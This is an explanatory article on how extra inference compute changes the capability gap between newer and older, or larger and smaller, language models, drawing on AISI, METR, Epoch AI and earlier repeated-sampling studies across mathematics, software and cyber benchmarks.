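# How inference compute changes the gap between more and less capable AI systems

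## What inference compute is and what is meant by a capability gap

Inference compute is the computation that a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. Researchers also call it test-time compute, to distinguish it from training compute, which is used to produce the model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improved through the early 2020s mainly because developers spent more and more on training. Since late 2024, developers have also devoted a great deal of compute to inference by letting trained models work longer on each task, which usually raises scores on hard tests.

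But the scores do not rise equally for every system, and researchers disagree about which systems gain most. If extra computation helps strong systems most, the gap between strong and weak ones widens as compute budgets grow. If weak systems gain as much or more, a company or government with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by buying more hardware. The answer affects how fast advanced capabilities spread and whether laws that classify models by training compute cover the right ones.

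### Where the computation goes

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model converts the text so far into rows of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

The arithmetic for each run is nearly the same whatever the token happens to be. A comma costs as much as the decisive step of a proof. So an ordinary model cannot put more computation into a hard problem by dwelling on one word; the extra computation has to come as extra tokens, in one long answer or spread over several. (Some experimental designs do loop over their own layers before they produce a token. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, describe a few.)

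Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, calculates that generating a token takes about 12·d² + 2·n·d operations in each layer, where d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent one token) and n is the number of tokens already in the text. Over all the layers, the 12·d² part adds up to roughly the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, because the model uses each parameter once per token. The 2·n·d part comes from attention, the step that relates the new token to all the earlier ones, so it grows with the length of the text. For a model with 175 billion parameters and a width of 12,288, attention adds about a tenth to the computation per token at 8,000 tokens and doubles it at about 74,000. A chain of reasoning twice as long therefore takes somewhat more than twice as much computation. It also takes longer, and according to *Self-Pruned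 Key-Value Attention* (2026), most of the delay comes from fetching the stored results for earlier tokens from memory.

For rough work people drop the attention term. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, use 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. (Press would put it at N, because he counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.)

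The token is therefore a natural unit, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures inference compute by the tokens a model generates or the reasoning paths it explores. Evaluators usually set a token budget, the largest number of tokens a system may use on one attempt at a task, but they differ in which tokens they count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts everything the model reads and writes. A large model also does more arithmetic per token than a small one, so two models with the same token budget may use different amounts of compute.

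### Ways to spend more

Niu and colleagues write the general case as a function F(f, x; c), where f is the trained model, x is the question, and c is the budget, which might be a number of attempts, reasoning steps or tool calls. Only c changes, while the model's parameters stay frozen. Any gain therefore applies only to the current task, and the system has to use the compute again for the next one.

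The simplest way to raise c is to use a longer chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can break a problem up, review its work and try another approach. Some methods lengthen the chain by inserting the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop. A longer chain doesn't always improve the answer, because an early mistake can carry through all the later steps.

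Another way to use more inference compute is to make more attempts. A model draws its tokens at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 10 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred. Researchers call this probability coverage, or pass@k.

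Coverage alone is of little use to someone who needs one answer, because something still has to select a correct attempt. A majority vote works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which it usually doesn't when its success rate is 1 per cent. A verifier is anything that judges whether an attempt is correct, such as a proof checker, a set of tests for a program, or another model. It can identify even a rare correct attempt, but its reliability depends greatly on which kind it is, and it can't find a correct solution if none of the attempts has one.

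In search with a verifier, the system builds a tree of partial solutions, scores the branches as it goes, and directs its remaining compute to the promising ones. This saves the compute needed to finish hopeless attempts, but a mistakenly low score early on can cut off a branch that would have worked.

Agent runs with tools can use far more compute than a single written answer. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes. The software adds each command's output to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. McFadyen and colleagues allow between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt in their main experiment, compared with 16,000 in the usual setting for one of the benchmarks they use. Runs of that length exceed the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. When the text passes 130,000 tokens, their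 software replaces the earlier part with a summary that the model writes.

These methods can be combined, and the distinction between serial and parallel scaling applies to all of them. Serial scaling uses the extra compute on one longer attempt, which leaves room to explore and to fix mistakes. Parallel scaling uses it on several independent attempts, any of which might succeed. In both cases, the user can match the amount of compute to the task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that someone can use 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else, whereas a model with ten times the training compute costs more to build however people use it.

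### OpenAI's o1 and the chart that came with it

Most of these techniques are older than the current interest in them. They became central with o1, a model that OpenAI announced on September 12, 2024. It was the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, to make the model productive over long chains of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose with both the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the compute spent on answering. OpenAI also reported scores for o1 with one attempt per problem, with a vote among 64 attempts, and with a learned scorer choosing from 1,000, so the first published results already covered both longer chains and more attempts.

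Soon afterwards, according to Forethought, unnamed employees of leading laboratories told reporters that attempts to scale up training well beyond GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, so the next gains seemed likely to come from inference.

### How to read an inference scaling curve

OpenAI's second plot was an inference scaling curve, which shows a system's score against the inference compute it is allowed to use. The horizontal axis on such charts is nearly always logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed factor, usually ten.

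Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line on this kind of chart looks like steady progress when returns are falling sharply. The line's equation is S = a + b·log₁₀(C), where S is the score, C the compute, and b the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. If b = 10 and a system scores 40 per cent with 100,000 tokens, it needs a million tokens for 50 per cent, 10 million for 60 and 100 million for 70. The first of these gains takes 900,000 more tokens and the last takes 90 million more. The paper adds that repeating the same basic attempt many times can produce much the same line.

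The line also cannot stay straight forever, because no score goes above 100 per cent. Over a wide enough range the curve is S-shaped. It is flat while the budget is too small for the system to solve anything, steep in the middle, and flat again at a plateau that may be well below 100 per cent.

One system's curve can be better than another's in several ways. It may lie further to the left, so that the system reaches the same scores with a constant fraction of the compute. It may be steeper, so that its advantage grows with compute. Or it may level off higher, so that the system reaches scores the other cannot reach with any amount of compute. The essay on log-x charts treats a shift to the left as the least impressive of these, and I think that is fair when the compute required rises exponentially anyway.

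The two curves show how the gap changes only if they cover the same range of compute. When OpenAI's o3 followed o1, the public chart of their results on a set of visual puzzles didn't show both systems at any shared compute budget. Even the lower-compute version of o3 used more than ten times as much compute as the lowest-compute version of o1. If a system's score is still rising at the highest compute tested, that score is a lower bound on what the system can do. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may also flatten because of a time limit or a cap on the number of rounds, in which case the system might have scored higher without that limit.

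### Three comparisons that people run together

Two such curves may move apart or closer together as compute increases, depending on which two systems they describe. "More capable" and "less capable" can refer to quite different pairs of systems.

Some studies compare a larger model with a smaller one. The comparison is cleanest when one developer releases both on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, uses such a pair from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. It has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion, but they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion per token, so their compute per token differs much less than their names suggest.

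Other studies compare newer models with older ones. McFadyen and colleagues compare three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), holding the prompts, tools and budgets fixed. The companies do not publish the sizes of these models. A later release may be larger, better trained for long tasks, or both, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

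The remaining comparison is between closed frontier models and open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines closed-weight models as those whose parameters are private, so people can use them only through interfaces the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The gap is usually measured by how many months earlier a closed model reached the same level as an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, states it both in months and in points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. This gap combines the effects of differences in model size, age, training methods and developers' resources.

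A result about one of these pairs may not hold for another. Suppose newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do. Small models will stay behind if the reason is size, but if the reason is a training method, a small model released next year may be trained with it too.

### How to measure the gap

A capability gap has no definite size until someone states the measure and the budget. Four measures recur in the literature:

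- Percentage points: the difference between two scores at the same budget, or the vertical distance between the curves.
- Log-odds: the difference in the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, a scale that gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100 per cent.
- Compute multiple: how many times more inference compute the weaker system needs to equal the stronger one, or the horizontal distance between the curves expressed as a ratio.
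- Time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a system completes at a stated success rate, often 50 or 80 per cent.

The gap between the same two curves can widen on one of these measures and stay constant on another. An overall score also combines reach, the share of tasks a system can solve at all within a budget, with reliability, how often it solves a task within its reach. AISI's *More compute, more capability* separates the two. A system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent, as does one that solves each task half the time, but extra attempts help only the second system.

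### Three positions

AISI argues that extra inference compute favours newer, more capable models, so larger budgets widen the gap. Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson provided the basis for the opposing view that inference compute can substitute for training compute, so a weaker system with enough of it can match a stronger one, at least on some tasks. Ruiloba Portilla offers evidence for a position between these two, that the effect depends on how hard the task is for the systems being compared. On this view, weaker systems gain at least as much as stronger ones on easy tasks, but stronger systems gain more on hard tasks.

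## The case that extra compute favours more capable systems

An agent that works for hundreds of rounds has to remember what it has tried, notice when a step has failed and find another way forward. Most models did this badly until late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 account of joint tests with the security company Irregular, reports that they usually lost track of the state of the task, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long stretches. With a larger budget, such models ran for more rounds but kept failing in the same ways. Their scores levelled off early, so evaluators had little reason to pay for longer runs.

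A stronger agent can solve more tasks with the same extra rounds because it makes fewer unrecoverable mistakes. Suppose two agents attempt a task that takes 1,000 steps. With a budget of 100 steps, neither can finish, so they score the same on it. With a budget of 1,000 steps, an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step will finish about one run in 23,000, while an agent with a 0.1 per cent chance will finish 37 per cent of its runs. Real mistakes are neither independent nor equally likely at every step, but the same effect occurs wherever errors accumulate faster than an agent can repair them.

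AISI and Irregular each used part of their private collections of cyber tasks to compare models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds, and both used software that condensed the earlier history so that the agent could keep going. Older and newer models both improved with the larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving for longer and could productively use 10 to 50 times the tokens that evaluations usually allow. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

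Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, and a run at AISI's limit cost only about $10 on average. Irregular tracks the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Even for a strong model, this falls at first as the budget grows but later rises, because the extra rounds are mostly wasted on runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve.

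AISI used the same kind of agent software for every model, which suggests that the difference came from the models, but it could not say how much the software contributed. Its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and it tested only cyber tasks.

### The AISI study of June 2026

McFadyen and colleagues studied the question beyond cybersecurity. Their study covers 12 models from April 2025 to April 2026 and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark includes all 12 models.

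| Benchmark | A typical task | Tasks | Token budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer an expert-level academic question | 100 | 5 million |
| TerminalBench | Do a technical job at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve an expert-level mathematics problem | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Respond to a medical conversation | 100 | 10 million |
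| SWE-Bench Pro | Change a real codebase so that it passes a set of tests | 100 | 30 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Break into a system and capture a hidden "flag" | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

Six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, each attempted every task on the first five benchmarks ten times. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Either way, the model could submit again, up to 999 times, until it ran out of tokens or a second model judged that three submissions in a row were the same in substance. For the two cyber benchmarks, the researchers reused earlier data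 on ten models for one and five for the other, with five attempts per task, all with feedback.

The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model received no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks and fell furthest on HealthBench.

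At the largest budget, newer models tended to score higher on every benchmark except HealthBench. The study measured this with Kendall's τ, which is +1 if the newer model in every pair scores higher, −1 if it always scores lower, and about 0 if release date makes no difference. τ was 0.94 on the Cyber CTFs, 0.87 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench.

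### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it can solve more tasks, because it solves them more reliably, or because it uses fewer tokens and so finishes before the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish these three effects. They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it at least twice, which rules out a single lucky run. They measure efficiency as the number of output tokens a successful attempt uses to get to its solution.

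For each benchmark they fit an equation of the form

outcome = α + β₁·g + β₂·π + β₃·g·π + error

where g is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models on the benchmark are one unit apart, and π is how often the models typically solve the task. The coefficient β₁ is therefore the predicted change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. For reach and reliability it reads as a change in a proportion, so that +0.25 means 25 percentage points. For efficiency the outcome is the base-10 logarithm of the tokens, so a coefficient of −0.3 means that the newest model needs about half as many.

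| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens to solve a task (log₁₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | +0.605 | −0.165 (not significant) |
| Cyber CTFs | +0.488 | +0.218 | −0.599 |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | +0.146 | −0.174 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.223 | +0.030 (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +0.097 | +0.009 (not significant) | −0.294 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | +0.102 | −0.092 |

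Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks and solved them more reliably on five. On the Cyber CTFs, the newest model also used about a quarter of the tokens (a coefficient of −0.599). The reduction was smaller or absent on the other benchmarks. On the four benchmarks where newer models used fewer tokens, they still did so when the researchers kept only the tasks that every model could solve, so the reduction doesn't come from comparing different sets of tasks.

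On three of the six benchmarks, the extra reach came mostly on harder tasks. The coefficient β₃ measures how the generational gain varies with difficulty. Because π is higher for easier tasks, a negative β₃ means the gain is larger on harder ones. For reach, β₃ was −0.779 on FrontierMath, −0.760 on the Cyber CTFs and −0.383 on TerminalBench, and close to zero on the other three benchmarks. This fits the argument that in long runs, a better agent gains most on tasks where a weaker one breaks down.

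The FrontierMath coefficients are the largest, but they are based on the weakest data. With only 12 problems, a gain of 0.631 in reach amounts to between seven and eight problems, and one unusual problem can shift the whole result. The problems are also public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. The averages also don't show losses on individual tasks. AISI reports, from an analysis it has not yet published, that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the collection.

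### Whether the curves move apart

Extra compute widens the gap if newer models' scores climb faster than older models' as the token budget grows. Getting further at 10 or 50 million tokens does not by itself show this, because a better model might lead by the same margin at every budget.

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply each model's curve rises between the point where it first solves 5 per cent of the tasks and the point where it flattens, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. On the Cyber CTFs, newer models had steeper curves almost without exception (τ = 0.94, across ten models). On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, τ was 0.60, which means that the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 pairs that six models make. Six models in random order would produce a τ at least that high about 7 per cent of the time, so this evidence is only fair. On SWE-Bench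 Pro (0.20), Humanity's Last Exam (0.07) and HealthBench (−0.07), the slope had little or nothing to do with release date.

The claim that extra compute favours newer models is therefore well supported for cyber tasks, plausible for mathematics and command-line work, and unsupported on the other three benchmarks by this measure. Newer models also tended to start solving tasks with less compute on every benchmark, so part of their lead does not depend on using large amounts of it.

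The points where the curves flatten show a similar pattern. The researchers call growth weak if, over the last doubling of the budget, scores rise at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier than the rest, while the later models mostly kept improving at larger budgets. One would expect this if weaker models run out of useful things to do, although the split was less clear without feedback. A flat curve can mean either that a model has failed or that it has almost finished. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off because it could get no further into the network, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off with most of the 32 steps done.

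On HealthBench, raising the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points, and all six models' scores had levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues leave three explanations open: the answers may depend on medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks, the model that marks them may be unable to recognise further improvement, or the benchmark may fit poorly with their agent software. Whichever is right, extra compute does not give stronger models a larger advantage on this test, because it barely helps any model.

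### Time horizons on cyber tasks

AISI also measures the gap in human working time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the 80 per cent time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models later beat that trend. The estimate allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI chose this low limit to keep results comparable over time, and because without it the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit understated what models could do, and AISI thought it understated the recent ones most.

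In *More compute, more capability*, AISI re-estimated horizons at larger budgets, using a statistical method that allows for runs cut short by the token limit. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models of the day (the frontier), it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models from the past year, the frontier trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of four months, for example, to two and a half.

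These are the most striking figures in favour of the view, and the least secure. According to the May report, the longest task in the collection takes a human 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models attempted. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not improve its success rate on them. The evidence that the horizon grows a good deal with the budget seems solid, but the 60 per cent figure depends on how the fitted curve behaves at lengths where there are few or no tasks.

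Two of the charts in *More compute, more capability* also use data that AISI labels as illustrative. One shows the curves for older, recent and frontier models spreading apart as compute increases. The other accompanies the claim that newer models gain more from extra compute. The measured support for that claim comes from the horizon estimates and from McFadyen and colleagues' curves, where it holds on some benchmarks but not others.

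### Longer tasks need more tokens

A larger budget should lengthen the horizon because tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens. AISI compared the human time for 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. The tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent ten times as many tokens, and with 0.7 it takes about five times as many. Because these are the lowest token counts for each task, the pattern can't be due merely to agents wasting tokens on hard problems.

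AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. These figures rise faster than the exponent implies. With an exponent of 1, an agent that uses 10,000 tokens on a one-minute task would use 600,000 on a one-hour task, which is less than a million. The figures are therefore best read as rough orders of magnitude.

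A fixed budget thus cuts off the longest tasks first, which only the stronger agents could have finished. The Last Ones, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, was never completed by any model with fewer than 30 million tokens. At a limit of 10 million, a model that could finish the attack with more tokens and a model that never could would both fail.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that people confuse a model doing better on the same task by thinking for longer with a longer task simply taking more tokens. According to the post, the second effect alone should produce a roughly linear relation between time horizon and compute. The distinction matters less for the gap between two systems than it may seem, because either way the stronger one needs the larger budget to show its lead. It matters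 more for what extra spending on compute can achieve, because if a long job simply requires more tokens, supplying them does not make a weak agent able to do it.

The horizon figures support the same conclusion. With an exponent of 1 or less, a 20-fold increase in the token budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million, should bring tasks at least 20 times as long within budget. The horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, so beyond some length the models were failing for reasons other than a shortage of tokens.

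The link between human effort and tokens may not hold everywhere. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the tokens that coding agents used on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, with experts' ratings of how hard the tasks were. The ratings predicted token use only weakly, and runs that used more tokens did not reliably succeed more often. This can be consistent with AISI's result, because AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task, whereas the SWE-bench figures cover all the tokens agents used, including wasted ones. A trend that is clear across very short and very long tasks can also disappear within a single benchmark. Still, the SWE-bench result means that difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how many tokens a particular run will use.

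### How far the pattern holds for software

AISI's two publications seem to conflict on software engineering. *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on software tasks from larger budgets, while McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

The gains start from different budgets. The 25 per cent gain comes from a tenfold increase, from 1 million tokens to 10 million. (AISI doesn't say whether it means percentage points or a proportional rise.) The smaller gains start from the most generous limits in published evaluations, which McFadyen and colleagues converted from hours or rounds to about 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Raising those limits to 10 million and 30 million multiplies the budget by only 1.4 and 1.9, and most of the improvement had already happened before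 the published limits were reached.

TerminalBench scores were still climbing substantially at the limit for all six models. A gain of 1.3 points from a 1.4-fold increase is a rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase, whereas SWE-Bench Pro was nearly flat, gaining about 1 point per tenfold increase. The starting point for TerminalBench was also generous, since 7.3 million tokens corresponds to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. The benchmark's ordinary rules would stop many runs far earlier.

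Other evidence suggests that large budgets add little on software tasks of moderate length. In November 2025 METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget up to then. The model used the tokens well, but the benefit beyond 5 million was modest. METR plotted the time horizons of several models against the tokens they had used, counting every unfinished run as a failure, and concluded that the models were unlikely to gain from larger budgets. It also tried software that condenses the history automatically, as AISI's does, but this did worse than METR's usual set-up. AISI cites METR's work as a reason to doubt that its own cyber results apply to all software engineering.

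This is less of a contradiction than it looks. METR put the model's 50 per cent time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes. If an agent uses roughly one million to a few million tokens on work that takes a human an hour, a budget of 5 million covers most of what such a model can do, and further tokens go to tasks it fails for other reasons. An agent that could manage tasks ten times as long could use the rest of the 32 million. On this reading, something other than the token budget limited the model METR tested, which is how AISI describes models from before the change in late 2025. METR's result does not rule out larger gains for newer models.

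METR's tasks can't settle the question for the newest models, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. But METR checks that each new model had enough tokens, so the objection that the budget was too small should apply less to its trend than to AISI's, which used a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

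Much longer software tasks exist. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code and match the original's output, including on tests the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters and biology tools. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they did not fully complete the task. Epoch AI and METR think the job would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. One run on another large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. On the current leaderboard, each attempt may use 10 billion tokens, a thousand times McFadyen and colleagues' limit for TerminalBench.

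The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the top score at the time, 56 per cent, and that every model still failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent, succeeding only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

At very large budgets, the newer models solve long tasks that the older ones don't, as the argument predicts. These figures don't measure the gap at small budgets, though the costs give some indication of it. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, and Opus 4.7 could not have finished its $251 task within that limit. The original programs are also open source, and the models have probably seen their code in training. However, Epoch AI found that the model succeeded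 on some programs it did not appear to have memorised and failed on some that it did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results by itself.

### Restarts and second tries

The evidence so far concerns a single long run. Splitting the same number of tokens across several separate attempts reduces the advantage of newer models.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with the whole budget to ten runs with a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten shorter runs raised the six models' average score from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench, and by 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. The gain tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks (τ was −0.73 on TerminalBench, −0.60 on FrontierMath, −0.47 on both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro). Three of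 the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

Part of the reason may be that a model that already solves most tasks in one run has fewer left to gain. But the three models that did worse on FrontierMath could have used the longer run they lost when the budget was divided. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where each task is a question that a model can answer without tools, ten short runs began to beat one long run at about 23,000 and 219,000 tokens respectively. On the three benchmarks that require long work with tools, short runs began to do better at between 5 million and 30 million tokens.

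Resubmission within a run shows a weaker version of the same pattern. It raised the average score on every benchmark, by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). Without feedback, newer models gained less from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam (τ = −0.47), TerminalBench (−0.28) and FrontierMath (−0.28), probably because they more often got the answer right the first time. On SWE-Bench Pro, release date made almost no difference, and on HealthBench, newer models gained somewhat more. With only six models, small values of τ are weak evidence of a trend.

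Telling the model whether it was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the remaining benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded. Feedback did not favour newer models. Its effect clearly varied with release date only on SWE-Bench Pro, where older models benefited more.

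Long runs may lose their advantage even for strong agents once the budget is large enough. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and measured solution quality with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of ten to one. Independent restarts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because a side that makes ten times as many attempts has ten-to-one odds of producing the best one. The agents' ratings rose throughout, and for part of the range they rose faster than restarts would. Then the gains slowed, and beyond a certain budget another separate attempt added more than a longer run.

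Someone with an older model can therefore recover some of the difference by starting again many times, as long as there is a way to identify an attempt that worked. McFadyen and colleagues' comparison used the benchmark's scoring to do this.

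## The case that weaker systems can make up the difference

The argument that weaker systems can make up the difference starts from a finding in AISI's tests that older models tended to gain most from restarts. A model that rarely solves a problem can still solve it with enough attempts, and a small model's attempts are cheap.

The strongest form of the argument is that inference compute can substitute for training compute. Users can concentrate inference compute on the few tasks that matter most to them, so a laboratory that can't afford to train a frontier model might still match frontier performance on those tasks.

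### An exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could use about a tenth of the training compute, with no loss of performance, by using roughly 10 to 100 times more inference compute.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $1 per task to run. At this rate, a model that costs $10 million to train could do the same tasks equally well for $10 to $100 each. The $90 million saved on training would cover the extra running costs of 10 million tasks at the lower price, or about 900,000 at the higher one. The smaller model therefore makes sense for a few thousand valuable research problems but not for a popular chatbot. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for training, so they only need to decide whether an answer is worth the price of the extra compute.

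The estimate predates reasoning models, and Ruiloba Portilla has since made a new one with more recent systems. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, add that much of the older analysis of language models covers settings where the right answer is already known, so nobody has to choose among attempts.

A single rate also hides large differences between tasks. Three papers from the summer of 2024, before OpenAI announced o1, showed where the substitution works and where it fails. Their models are long out of date, but later versions of the argument still depend on their methods.

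### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest method, which is to give a model the same problem many times, in this case up to 10,000. It measured coverage, here the share of problems with at least one right answer. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, open-weight models from Meta with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and competitive programming (CodeContests). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, another open-weight model, made 250 attempts at each repair in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench.

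OpenAI's GPT-4o beat the other models on every task when each had one attempt, but with enough attempts they all passed its single-attempt score. On SWE-bench Lite, repeated attempts raised the score of DeepSeek's model from 15.9 to 56 per cent, while the best single-attempt system of the time scored 43 per cent. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 per cent of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue solved 24 per cent for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7 per cent for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts, and a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests.

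These comparisons are uneven because only the weaker model gets extra attempts. But when Brown and colleagues gave the two Llama models equal inference compute, measured in arithmetic operations, the 8B model had higher coverage than the 70B model at every budget on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F. On CodeContests, the 70B model almost always had higher coverage.

Either model can do better for the same compute, depending on the problem. The 8B model can make about nine attempts with the compute the 70B model uses for one. If the small model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, nine attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent, so the larger model has to solve that problem more than 37 per cent of the time to do better. If the small model's chance is 0.1 per cent, nine attempts raise it to only 0.9 per cent. When successes are this rare, the larger model does better if its chance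 per attempt is more than nine times as high. A ratio that large is easy to imagine on a hard programming problem, but it is impossible on one that the small model solves a fifth of the time.

Much weaker models also gained from extra attempts, but not on every benchmark. Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27 per cent of MATH problems with one attempt and 57 per cent with 10,000. Some of this gain could be lucky guessing, since only the final answer counts. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions and found valid reasoning in more than 90 per cent, but those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems. On CodeContests, none of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any problems in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too little code. Extra attempts help only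 if a model has some chance of solving the problem on each attempt.

When coverage was plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, the curves of models from the same family had about the same slope and differed mainly in how far to the right they lay. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage, at both low and high levels. If its attempts are cheaper by more than that multiple, it reaches the same coverage for less money. On cyber tasks, AISI found that newer models had steeper curves, but it measured single long runs by successive generations of models.

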